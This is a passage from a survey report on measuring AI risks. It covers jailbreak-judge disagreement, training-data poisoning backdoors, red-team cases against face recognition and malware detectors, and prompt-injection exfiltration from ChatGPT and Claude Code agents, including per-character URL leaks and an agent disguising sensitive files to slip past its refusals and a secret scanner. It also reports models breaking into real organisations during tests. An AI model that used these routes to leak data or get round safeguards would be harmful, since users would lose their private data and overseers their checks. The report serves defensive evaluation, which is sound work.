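By the researcher's labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges gave the same label to 928 answers, 918 of them failures and 10 successes. Their labels differed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes.

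Some of the disagreement came from errors. OpenAI's moderation classifier received only the answer, without the request, and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The definition of harm also caused disagreement. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. The threshold mattered too. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

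These differences could reverse a conclusion. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under one classifier and Llama 3 under OpenAI's, while the human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models. The human labels are also fallible, since one person assigned them and could not verify every claim about an unfamiliar country.

All eight judges did agree that the second attack, which alters the model itself, was far more successful. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's, depending on the judge and the model. This attack requires a copy of the model's parameters, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers does not face the same risk. For an openly published model, these results suggest that trained refusals offer little protection against someone determined to remove them.

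### Whether dangerous answers create dangerous abilities

A judge can't tell from reading a laboratory protocol whether a beginner could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners directly in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the safeguards worked.

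The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The target was an adeno-associated virus, which researchers routinely use to deliver genes. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
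| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The reassuring result in the first row is weak evidence because only nine people finished. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

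The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for these tasks.

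The models helped most where participants needed step-by-step instructions. For the DNA task, they often recommended wrong sequences or materials, and beginners could not recognize the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. A model's high score on a written biology test is therefore poor evidence of what it enables a beginner to do.

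The danger could be greater than the trial found. Participants' work was easier than a real attacker's because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, but they had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in using language models. The models date from the summer of 2025. Trained biologists might also gain more from the models, because they would notice mistakes and know what to ask next.

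Persuasion also has to be measured on people, since a judge can recognise a persuasive style but can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and others ran large experiments in which British participants discussed political issues with language models. Extra training and suitable instructions made the models considerably more persuasive but tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, so the experiments show how persuasive a model can be once it has someone's attention, but not how often a campaign would get that attention.

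### Ordinary users who meet harm by accident

In the studies by Ganguli, Deng and Wan, every user was trying to get a harmful answer. Even the imaginary yoga instructor's prompts began as harmful requests from a standard test. Safeguards against such users are designed to detect bad intentions, so an ordinary user, who has none, may never trigger a refusal or filter.

A patient might write to their clinician that they see no point in going on after their test results, and then ask when their next appointment is. If the assistant politely replies with only the date, a judge that looks for offensive or dangerous text will miss the harm, which is that the reply ignores the patient's distress. To catch this, a tester has to write messages from people in distress and have someone with clinical training read the answers.

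In 2025, Jared Moore and others compared chatbots' answers with the standards expected of therapists. The chatbots sometimes encouraged delusions or answered a question literally when its context suggested a risk of suicide. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The researchers wrote or selected the messages, so the results do not show how often chatbots respond this way in real conversations.

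Innocent questions can also lead models to make false statements about real people. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 invented more answers than the older o1 on PersonQA, an OpenAI test that uses questions about publicly known facts about individuals, partly because o3 made more claims overall. The test measures how often a model gets facts wrong, but it counts a wrong birthday the same as a false accusation of fraud.

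In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) comes closer to measuring statements that matter to someone's reputation by asking models about "Kinder der Landstrasse". Through this programme, the Swiss foundation Pro Juventute took about 600 children from their Yenish families between 1926 and 1973. Some questions came with an ordinary context, such as civics homework. A reply failed if it did not mention that the children had been taken away or placed elsewhere.

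Apertus, an openly published model from a publicly funded Swiss project, failed 75% of the time in its 8-billion-parameter version and 22% in its 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller version failed every time the question used the programme's official name, which translates as "relief work", and usually described a charity for children. When asked what had happened to Yenish children in those years, it mostly described the forced removals, so it had learned the facts but didn't give them to pupils who used the official name.

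### Stereotypes

Otroshi Shahreza also tested stereotypes with short stories that don't indicate who is to blame. In one, an Afghan father and a Swiss father each have a daughter in the same school class, and one forbids his daughter to take swimming lessons. The model can choose either father or answer that there isn't enough information to tell. He repeated each question with the options in a different order, and also asked which father allows the lessons.

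When the story did not identify the responsible person, the smaller Apertus model blamed the stereotyped person in 28% of cases and the other person in 2%. It always answered correctly when the story did identify the responsible person. Larger models were not reliably less biased. The rate was 12% for the larger Apertus model, but among Alibaba's Qwen3 models it rose from 8% for the smaller to 27% for the larger. The larger version of Google's Gemma 4 had a rate of 0%.

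The language of the question could change the ranking. In German, the stereotype rate was 35% for the smaller Apertus model and 7% for the larger, but in English the rates were 19% and 25%. An English-only test would have suggested that the larger model was no improvement. These figures are rough because the 896 pairs of questions came from only 17 stories. For the smaller model, they provide about as much information as 40 independent pairs, and the 95% interval around its 28% rate runs from 14% to 41%.

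These tests are related to those for unequal error rates in predictive models, but they measure errors differently. The hospital can compare the readmission model's scores with what happened to each patient, but there is no outcome to check a story about two fathers against, so the tester has to construct cases where any confident answer is wrong.

### Poisoned training documents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a language model by adding documents to its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for the largest models.

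Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

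The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the documents' smaller share of the training text.

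Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a second experiment with a more serious goal, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, raising clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests. If the same holds for the email assistant, the hospital could not counter a planted batch of letters by adding more genuine ones.

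It is not known whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished commercial model. Developers train a model further after it has learned from web text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors persist through realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study did not include models with more than 13 billion parameters or attempts to plant complicated behaviour, such as making an agent misuse its tools in certain situations. Defenders have one advantage because the attacker must settle on the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

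### How language and training stage change the risk

Apertus is unusually useful for studying how training affects risk because its developers published the model at several stages. Otroshi Shahreza used it to test confidentiality. He gave the model a system prompt like one that a hospital's patient portal or a tax office might use, with invented records of three people. The prompt said that only one of them was logged in and that the model must never reveal the others' data. That user then asked about another person in direct or indirect requests of one or two ordinary sentences, without a jailbreak.

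The smaller model revealed protected data after 26% of direct requests and 96% of indirect ones, compared with 4% and 95% for the larger model. A red team that tried only direct requests would have concluded that the larger model was much safer. A stricter rule in the system prompt lowered the rate for indirect requests only to 93% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger one. The larger Gemma 4 model revealed no protected data in either test, so not all language models have this weakness.

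The user's language made little difference to Apertus. For the smaller model, indirect requests succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time in English, German, French, Italian, Romansh and Swiss German. Other models varied much more. The European model EuroLLM 22B leaked after 84% of indirect requests in German but only 18% in Romansh, which has few speakers. This contrasts with earlier research, which found weaker safeguards in languages with little training data. EuroLLM may be worse at interpreting requests in Romansh, in which case this protection would disappear as its Romansh improved. The developers' own safety evaluation of Apertus did not include Romansh or Swiss German.

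The next table shows the smaller model at each stage of its training. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers. The second stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In the third, the model learned to prefer answers that another model had judged more helpful. The last stage used feedback based on the Apertus Charter, the developers' statement of values, which includes protecting personal information. The final column gives the developers' own measure of how well the model follows that charter.

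| Training stage | Leaks after direct requests | Leaks after indirect requests | Removes an author's credit on request | Charter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 30% | 71% | 42% | 33 |
| Checkable answers | 29% | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Preferred answers | 26% | 97% | 56% | 57 |
| Charter | 26% | 96% | 54% | 67 |

The charter score doubled while leaks after indirect requests rose by 25 percentage points. One plausible reason is that the second and third stages rewarded correct and helpful answers, and supplying another patient's details helps the person who asked. Otroshi Shahreza notes that his experiment cannot establish this cause. A hospital therefore needs to test a model again after every round of training for the particular failures that matter to its patients, because the general score can improve while one of those failures gets worse.

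Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leak data in that reasoning, which some products display or save in logs. Olmo 3.1 32B Think almost never revealed a record in its answers, but protected data appeared in its reasoning in about half of its replies. Refusals can reveal private information too. When asked whether another person had a mental health diagnosis, the larger Qwen3 model refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who did not. For most people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". A filter that searches for names and numbers would not have caught this leak.

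Language models wrote the test requests and checked the translations, and no native speakers reviewed them, so small differences between languages deserve little weight. The experiment also tested models alone, without access controls like those a shared document store needs.

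## What professional and public red teams have reported

A professional red team attacks a whole working system and can use any weakness it finds, including a borrowed password, whereas an experiment usually isolates one weakness, such as a classifier misreading an altered photograph. Red team reports therefore show how attackers can combine weaknesses. They are weaker evidence of how often an attack would work, because teams rarely publish how many of their attempts failed.

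### A printed pattern against a face identification service

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government agencies, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue includes both incidents caused by real attackers and exercises by researchers. MITRE breaks each case into steps and names the technique used in each step. It labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, depending on how far the evidence has moved from research towards real attacks.

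In one exercise, MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial service that identifies people by their faces:

1. The team gathered information about the model and logged in to the service with a valid account.
2. It queried the model through the service's programming interface to find out which people the model could identify.
3. It collected similar public data and trained a substitute model.
4. It used the substitute to design a pattern that would make the model see a chosen person.
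5. It printed the pattern and placed it where the camera would see it.
6. The service made the wrong identification that the team wanted.

Step 4 used a method called expectation over transformation, which designs a pattern to survive changes in angle, distance and light. In its usual form, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that maximises

average over T of log P(t | T(x + δ))

Here x is a picture of the scene, T is a random change such as a rotation or a shadow, and P is the probability that the substitute model gives to the target person t.

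Steps 1 and 2 required hardly any knowledge of machine learning, but step 2 was itself a privacy leak. The people that such a service recognises might be staff of a secure building or suspects in an investigation.

The exercise shows that a printed attack can work on a commercial product. But MITRE's account of the steps gives no success rate, and in published experiments impersonation often failed once attackers had to print their patterns, so the team may have needed many attempts.

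### Microsoft's operation against an Azure service

Microsoft's red team relied more heavily on ordinary intrusion when it attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. Its aim was to disrupt the service, according to AVID (2023), an open database of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE records these steps:

1. The team researched the target model.
2. It entered the network with a valid account.
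3. It found the model's file and the training data, and copied both out by conventional means.
4. Working offline with the copies, it created inputs that the model would get wrong.
5. It reached the live model through an exposed programming interface and checked that the inputs worked there too.
6. It submitted them again as the real attack and achieved its goals.

Stealing the model gave the team white-box access. It also let the team do most of its trial and error in private, so anyone monitoring the live service for suspicious queries would have seen few failed attempts.

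Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* appears to describe the same exercise. The target was a web portal for requesting computing resources, where a model decided which physical machine would run each new program. An attacker who can influence that decision might send so many programs to one machine that everything on it slows down. The team started with working credentials because it assumed attackers could get some, for example by phishing. The exercise therefore did not test how hard it is to get in.

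A red team could repeat this operation on the readmission model, starting with a billing clerk's login. If the model's file were on a shared drive next to the patient records it was trained on, an attacker could read the records directly and would not need membership inference.

In another exercise, a Microsoft team tested a new product for running AI on or near local devices. The team didn't need to steal any files, because the model on which the product was based was publicly available. They wrote a program that kept altering an image, in ways too small for a person to notice, until the model got it wrong. Attackers can therefore practise on a published model before attacking a product built on it.

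### Attacks on security software

Many of the older exercises in ATLAS target predictive models that detect malicious emails, files or network traffic. Attackers can easily submit inputs to such models, since anyone can send an email. In three cases, the product also revealed information that helped the researchers get past it.

| Product | What it gave away | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
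| ProofPoint's email filter | The score of each message, in the message's header | Sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used it to write malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably |
| Cylance's malware detector | Detailed logs that showed how features of a file affected its score | Discovered a second model that could overrule the main one, and added features of harmless files to malware |
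| Kaspersky's malware detector | The software on the user's computer that picks out features of a file and sends them to the cloud | Worked out which features mattered, trained a substitute, and altered malicious files until most of them got through |

Small changes were also enough to evade a model that detects the random-looking domain names infected computers use to contact their controllers. Before the attack, the model detected more than 70% of the names for only 16 of 64 families of malicious software. After researchers inserted one string into each name, it detected less than 25% for each of those 16 families.

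These products have probably changed since, so the particular attacks may no longer work. But the cases are better evidence about real products than most CIFAR-10 experiments, because the researchers had to produce files that still ran and emails that still delivered their message.

In another exercise, researchers planted a backdoor without touching any training data. They took apps from the Google Play store, extracted the models inside and added a small network that detects a visual trigger. When the trigger appears in front of the phone's camera, the added network replaces the model's answer with one the attacker chose. This worked in several apps where safety depends on the model. An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone.

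Generative AI can also help attack predictive AI. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an exercise by the red team of iProov, a biometrics company. Banks and other firms often ask new customers to prove their identity with a phone camera. The team used widely available software to swap one face for another and fed the result to an identity-check app through a virtual camera. In a test environment, the swapped face passed the checks meant to confirm that a live person is present. This attack avoids the difficulties of printed patterns because the false image never passes through a real lens. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such checks can fail, and a test environment may lack some of the protections of a bank's live system.

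### DARPA's SABER programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, doubts that existing tests show how vulnerable AI would be on a battlefield. In *SABER*, which describes a programme to build a red team for military AI, DARPA accepts that researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoning, printed patches and model theft. But they usually worked in simulations or well-controlled surroundings, and DARPA says that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, where the risks "remain largely unknown".

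RAND's desert test supports part of this argument. Its printed patches did much worse than its digital ones, which suggests that academic success rates are too high for this kind of attack. The test provides much less evidence about an enemy who captures a drone, copies its model and prepares an attack offline, as Microsoft's team did with the Azure model.

SABER's red team is meant to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA also wants to give the Department of Defense a lasting process for such tests. Its description of the programme contains no results, so the strongest public evidence on military systems remains work such as RAND's.

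### Microsoft's tests of generative products

When Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, the team mostly looked for conventional security flaws and for evasion attacks on predictive models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that the team carried out on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. Some of the products were bare models, and others were applications built around a model.

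The team describes each finding by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Suppose a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction, and an assistant that summarises the inbox then shows the user a malicious link. The system is the assistant and the actor is the scammer. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software. The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm, so this scheme covers failures that the NIST catalogue leaves out.

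In 2021 Microsoft's red team focused on application security. As the company put language models into more of its products, the team devoted a growing share of its operations to finding harmful content, though it still tests for stolen data and leaked credentials. This shift reflects what the company chose to test and is not evidence that predictive models became safer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases:

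| System | Actor | Weakness | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Insufficient safety training | Content that helps with illegal acts |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | Financial loss or identity theft |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Improper safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
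| Image generator | Average user | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Outdated software | Access to internal systems |

The model that reads images usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture. Its developers had apparently made text input much safer than image input.

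For the scam, the team got a leading model to carry out the task, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that someone could build an automated scammer from available parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many people it would deceive, which would require a trial with real listeners.

Team members tested the chatbot by playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. They were still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging its answers, and they published no failure rate.

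The team gave the image generator prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning their sex. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures can reveal a strong tendency but not measure it precisely. If 40 showed a male boss, for example, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 67% to 89%.

The flaw in the video application came from an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, so a red team that tested only the AI model would have missed it. An attacker could upload a file that made the server send requests to internal systems on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

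### The rule about private data

In one operation, a Microsoft team exploited flaws in a model together with flaws in the software around it. The team first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover internal functions. It then hid an instruction that made the model write a script to call those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

The team wrote these injections by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better, partly because few commercial systems give outsiders the access needed to compute gradients. They cite a study in which Giovanni Apruzzese and others examined 100 web pages that had got past a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

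Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from this experience and from theoretical work that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume that the model can produce any output and that it will reveal any private information also in its input.

The hospital should therefore treat every record the email assistant fetches while reading a stranger's message as visible to that stranger.

The theoretical support for the rule is weaker than it sounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a long enough prompt can elicit any output that has some chance of appearing, but the proof by Wolf and colleagues depends on assumptions that a system with filters and length limits may not meet. The rule is still a sensible basis for design, because the hospital cannot list every attack in advance. It does not predict what will usually happen, since most strangers' emails contain no attack and newer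 models resist many of those that do.

A more capable model is not always safer. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A larger model is also more likely to interpret a malicious instruction in an unusual encoding that a small model could not interpret, so testers can skip such attacks on small models.

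Microsoft had given its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the team found that the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. These languages have far more training text than a language such as Romansh, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call for further tests on languages with less training text.

### Public exercises

Public events bring in people a company would be unlikely to hire. In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON, where Twitter had held its bounty two years earlier, hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge with White House support. More than two thousand visitors each got less than an hour at a laptop to attack language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They did not know which model they were attacking, and could choose among tasks such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the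 model to claim to be human, or eliciting false or discriminatory statements.

One student obtained the credit card number by getting the model to treat it as his name. Another persuaded a model to agree to a wrong sum. The organisers later reported that successful attacks were often hard to distinguish from ordinary prompts, which makes them hard to filter. They published the conversations for other researchers to study. The share of attempts that succeeded is less useful, because participants chose their own tasks and earned points for successes, so the figure depends on the contest's design as much as on the models.

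In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. Participants from nine Asian countries, including specialists in language and culture, looked for stereotypes in four models. One was SEA-LION, which Singapore had developed for Southeast Asian languages. Participants wrote prompts in English and in their own languages, and judged the answers by what would cause offence in their own countries.

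Participants found gender stereotypes more often than other kinds and recorded more successes in regional languages than in English. That fits the concern that developers test mostly in English, though the counts also depend on how many attempts people made in each language. The event's main advantage was the participants' local judgement, because a tester in California could easily miss an insult to a particular province or caste.

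In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran the largest of these events, a prize competition to attack AI agents, with backing from the UK AI Security Institute. Andy Zou and others later described the competition in a paper. The agents were built on leading models and did simulated jobs in areas such as shopping, finance and healthcare. An attack counted if the agent broke a stated rule, for instance by disclosing confidential data or making a forbidden payment.

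Participants submitted well over a million attacks, and tens of thousands succeeded. That is a small percentage, but participants could retry as often as they liked and eventually broke every agent. Indirect injections worked more often than direct ones. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant. An attacker could therefore develop an injection on a cheap model and then use it against the hospital's assistant.

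### What developers disclose in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model's performance on harmful requests, users' wellbeing and bias as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5.

In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. The decline on surveillance matters for privacy because someone who asks for help with tracking may be stalking a former partner. In single exchanges, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs.

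Anthropic also tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A greater willingness to help could explain both results. The extra help with security tasks benefits Anthropic's customers, but the product safeguards have to block more malicious requests.

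*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card reports that it performed "similarly or better" on every injection test, but also identifies one respect in which it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. The announcement does not mention this weakness.

Published injection rates also depend heavily on test conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes the figure in its headline from the card for the older Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate per attempt was 0.5%. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat found a rate of zero in a restricted coding environment after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time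 without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

All of these numbers are accurate, but they measure different things. For its email assistant, the hospital would want the success rate of attacks on an agent that reads email, with the same safeguards the assistant will have, by an attacker who can email it every day. Schneier on Security quotes a success rate on Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2% for 15 attempts.

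According to VentureBeat, the only prompt injection score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 measures resistance to known attacks, with higher scores being better, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. Known attacks are also the easiest to resist, as CAISI's tests with new attacks showed. On the Gray Swan test, which was run on both companies' models, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time, almost the same rate as for the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

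Harmful output also depends on how people access the model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website than through its programming interface, because the website adds safety instructions to the system prompt. A hospital that builds its assistant on the interface would have to write and test such instructions itself.

Anthropic names two external organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release, Frontier Design and METR. Their involvement makes it harder for the company to overlook a serious problem, but they did not necessarily repeat every test in the card.

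### What selection and confidentiality hide

A catalogue of successful attacks cannot be used to estimate how often attacks fail. MITRE relies partly on companies and other contributors to propose cases for its ATLAS catalogue, and a team that fails to fool a face recogniser has little reason to submit the attempt. Suppose 100 teams attack such systems, ten succeed and five of those publish. The catalogue would then contain five successes and no failures, just as it would if only five teams had tried and all had succeeded.

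Microsoft's report has a similar gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose five cases from more than 80 operations and did not name the products. They don't report how many operations found a serious flaw, how many flaws the company fixed, or how long the fixes took. The red team identifies risks, and other staff decide what to do about them. The cases are convincing evidence that these failures can happen in commercial products, but a customer can't use them to compare Microsoft's products with anyone else's.

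Some reports never become public. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised data about AI incidents with one another. Companies are more likely to admit failures under such terms, so members may learn about an attack early. But patients and journalists are not members, and anonymising the data can remove the facts they would need to tell whether a particular hospital's software was affected.

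Anthropic publishes only redacted versions of its risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of the redactions, so readers can see that something is missing, but they have to trust the company about whether and why the omissions matter. A developer may also overlook incidents in its own records. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests only when it reviewed old transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

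Keeping the details of a flaw secret can be reasonable until it is fixed, because publishing them would help attackers. That secrecy can be brief, as in a recent exercise in MITRE's catalogue. Microsoft researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read sensitive system files when it ran inside an automated process on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They got the agent to disguise what it had read, so that neither its own refusals nor GitHub's password scanner stopped the leak. Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the files on May 5. A month later, Microsoft published the method and a list of other tools through which the agent might leak data if users configured it carelessly.

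## Leaks and failures observed in deployed systems

Red team reports describe what an attacker could do to a system, but not whether anyone outside the team has done it. Evidence from systems in public use comes in three grades. A demonstrated flaw is one that researchers exploit in a live product, usually on their own accounts. A measured leak is one in which researchers observe strangers obtaining data that passed through a live service. The strongest evidence is harm to real people or organisations.

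Evidence of a leak can be graded by how much is known. A researcher who makes a hospital's email assistant forward an invented patient's letter from a test inbox has demonstrated a flaw. If the hospital adds a fake patient to its records, with a telephone number that appears nowhere else, and a stranger calls that number, the hospital has measured a leak. If a real patient's employer learns her diagnosis through a leak, the leak has harmed her. These grades don't measure importance, so a demonstrated flaw that affects millions of accounts can matter more than one misdirected letter.

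### Fraud and wrongful arrest through face recognition

A tax fraud in China is one of the clearest cases of harm from an attack on predictive AI. Two people bought identity details and sharp photographs of faces on the black market, and used software to turn the photographs into videos of the faces blinking. They used modified phones to send these videos to the tax authority's identity check in place of the camera's picture. They then used a shell company to issue false tax invoices.

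MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million. In 2021, the *South China Morning Post* reported a similar figure for the value of the false invoices, so the tax lost may have been smaller.

The face recogniser may well have matched every face correctly, because the photographs showed the people whose identities the fraudsters were using. The system failed because it relied on the phone to send live video. Training the recogniser to resist printed glasses or stickers would not have stopped the fraud.

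Face recognition has also harmed people when nobody attacked it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a face recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video. The false match led to his arrest because officers treated a possible lead as an identification. They held him for about 30 hours, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000.

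### Attacks on spam, malware and phishing filters

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark a message as spam or "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that advanced groups of spammers were trying to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

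Suppose users have reported an advertisement as spam 1,000 times and as legitimate 50 times. If spammers then falsely report it as legitimate 5,000 times, the share of "legitimate" reports rises from about 5% to 83%. A filter can counter this by giving less weight to reports from new or suspicious accounts. Bursztein's account is good evidence that criminals try to poison deployed models, but weak evidence about how much extra spam reached users' inboxes.

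The poisoning of VirusTotal is harder to interpret. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how dozens of antivirus programs classify it. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to make many variants of one file and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants didn't run, but antivirus programs still assigned them to the same family.

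Security companies train detectors on files from such sites, so a detector could learn to associate the ransomware with features of broken files. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the case as a real incident, but nobody has publicly identified the uploader or shown that any detector got worse.

Both systems learned from material that strangers could submit. The readmission model is less exposed, provided the hospital controls who can add records.

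Criminals evade filters more often than they poison them, and they rarely seem to need advanced methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, examines 100 phishing pages that got past a detector designed to spot imitations of well-known brands. The attackers used simple tricks, such as cropping a logo, which can disrupt an automated comparison without confusing a person. The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence, since the researchers saw the finished pages and not how the attackers made them. The study also doesn't show how often simple tricks fail, because every page in the sample had already evaded the detector.

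### Disclosed flaws in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can connect to a user's email, file storage and other services, so a flaw in it can expose much more than the conversation. Security researchers disclosed several such flaws in 2025 and 2026. The attacks all used prompt injection and differed mainly in how they sent the data out.

The security company Radware first demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack in which a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent add data from the user's Gmail inbox to a web address that the attacker controlled. The agent opened the address from OpenAI's cloud, so security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not detect the request. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses.

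Radware's Zvika Babo then got around this restriction with an attack he called ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the attacker supplied a set of complete URLs, one for each letter or digit. ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order, without altering any of them. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their email. Babo also made the attack persist, so that the attacker would receive later conversations too.

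In March 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed a leak through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a website's numerical address. The name a computer looks up can contain data, which the domain's owner can then read. According to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*, an injected prompt could use DNS lookups to take information from a conversation without the user knowing.

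The flaw in Check Point's September 2026 finding let an attacker steal data from another customer's ChatGPT account. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed workspace for one account. Containers could not contact each other directly, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software and leave notes there for the others to read. The attacker used these notes to pass instructions to the victim's ChatGPT and to collect the stolen data. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the attacker first had to deliver a prompt or shared conversation that made ChatGPT look at the notes.

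| Flaw | Data within reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|
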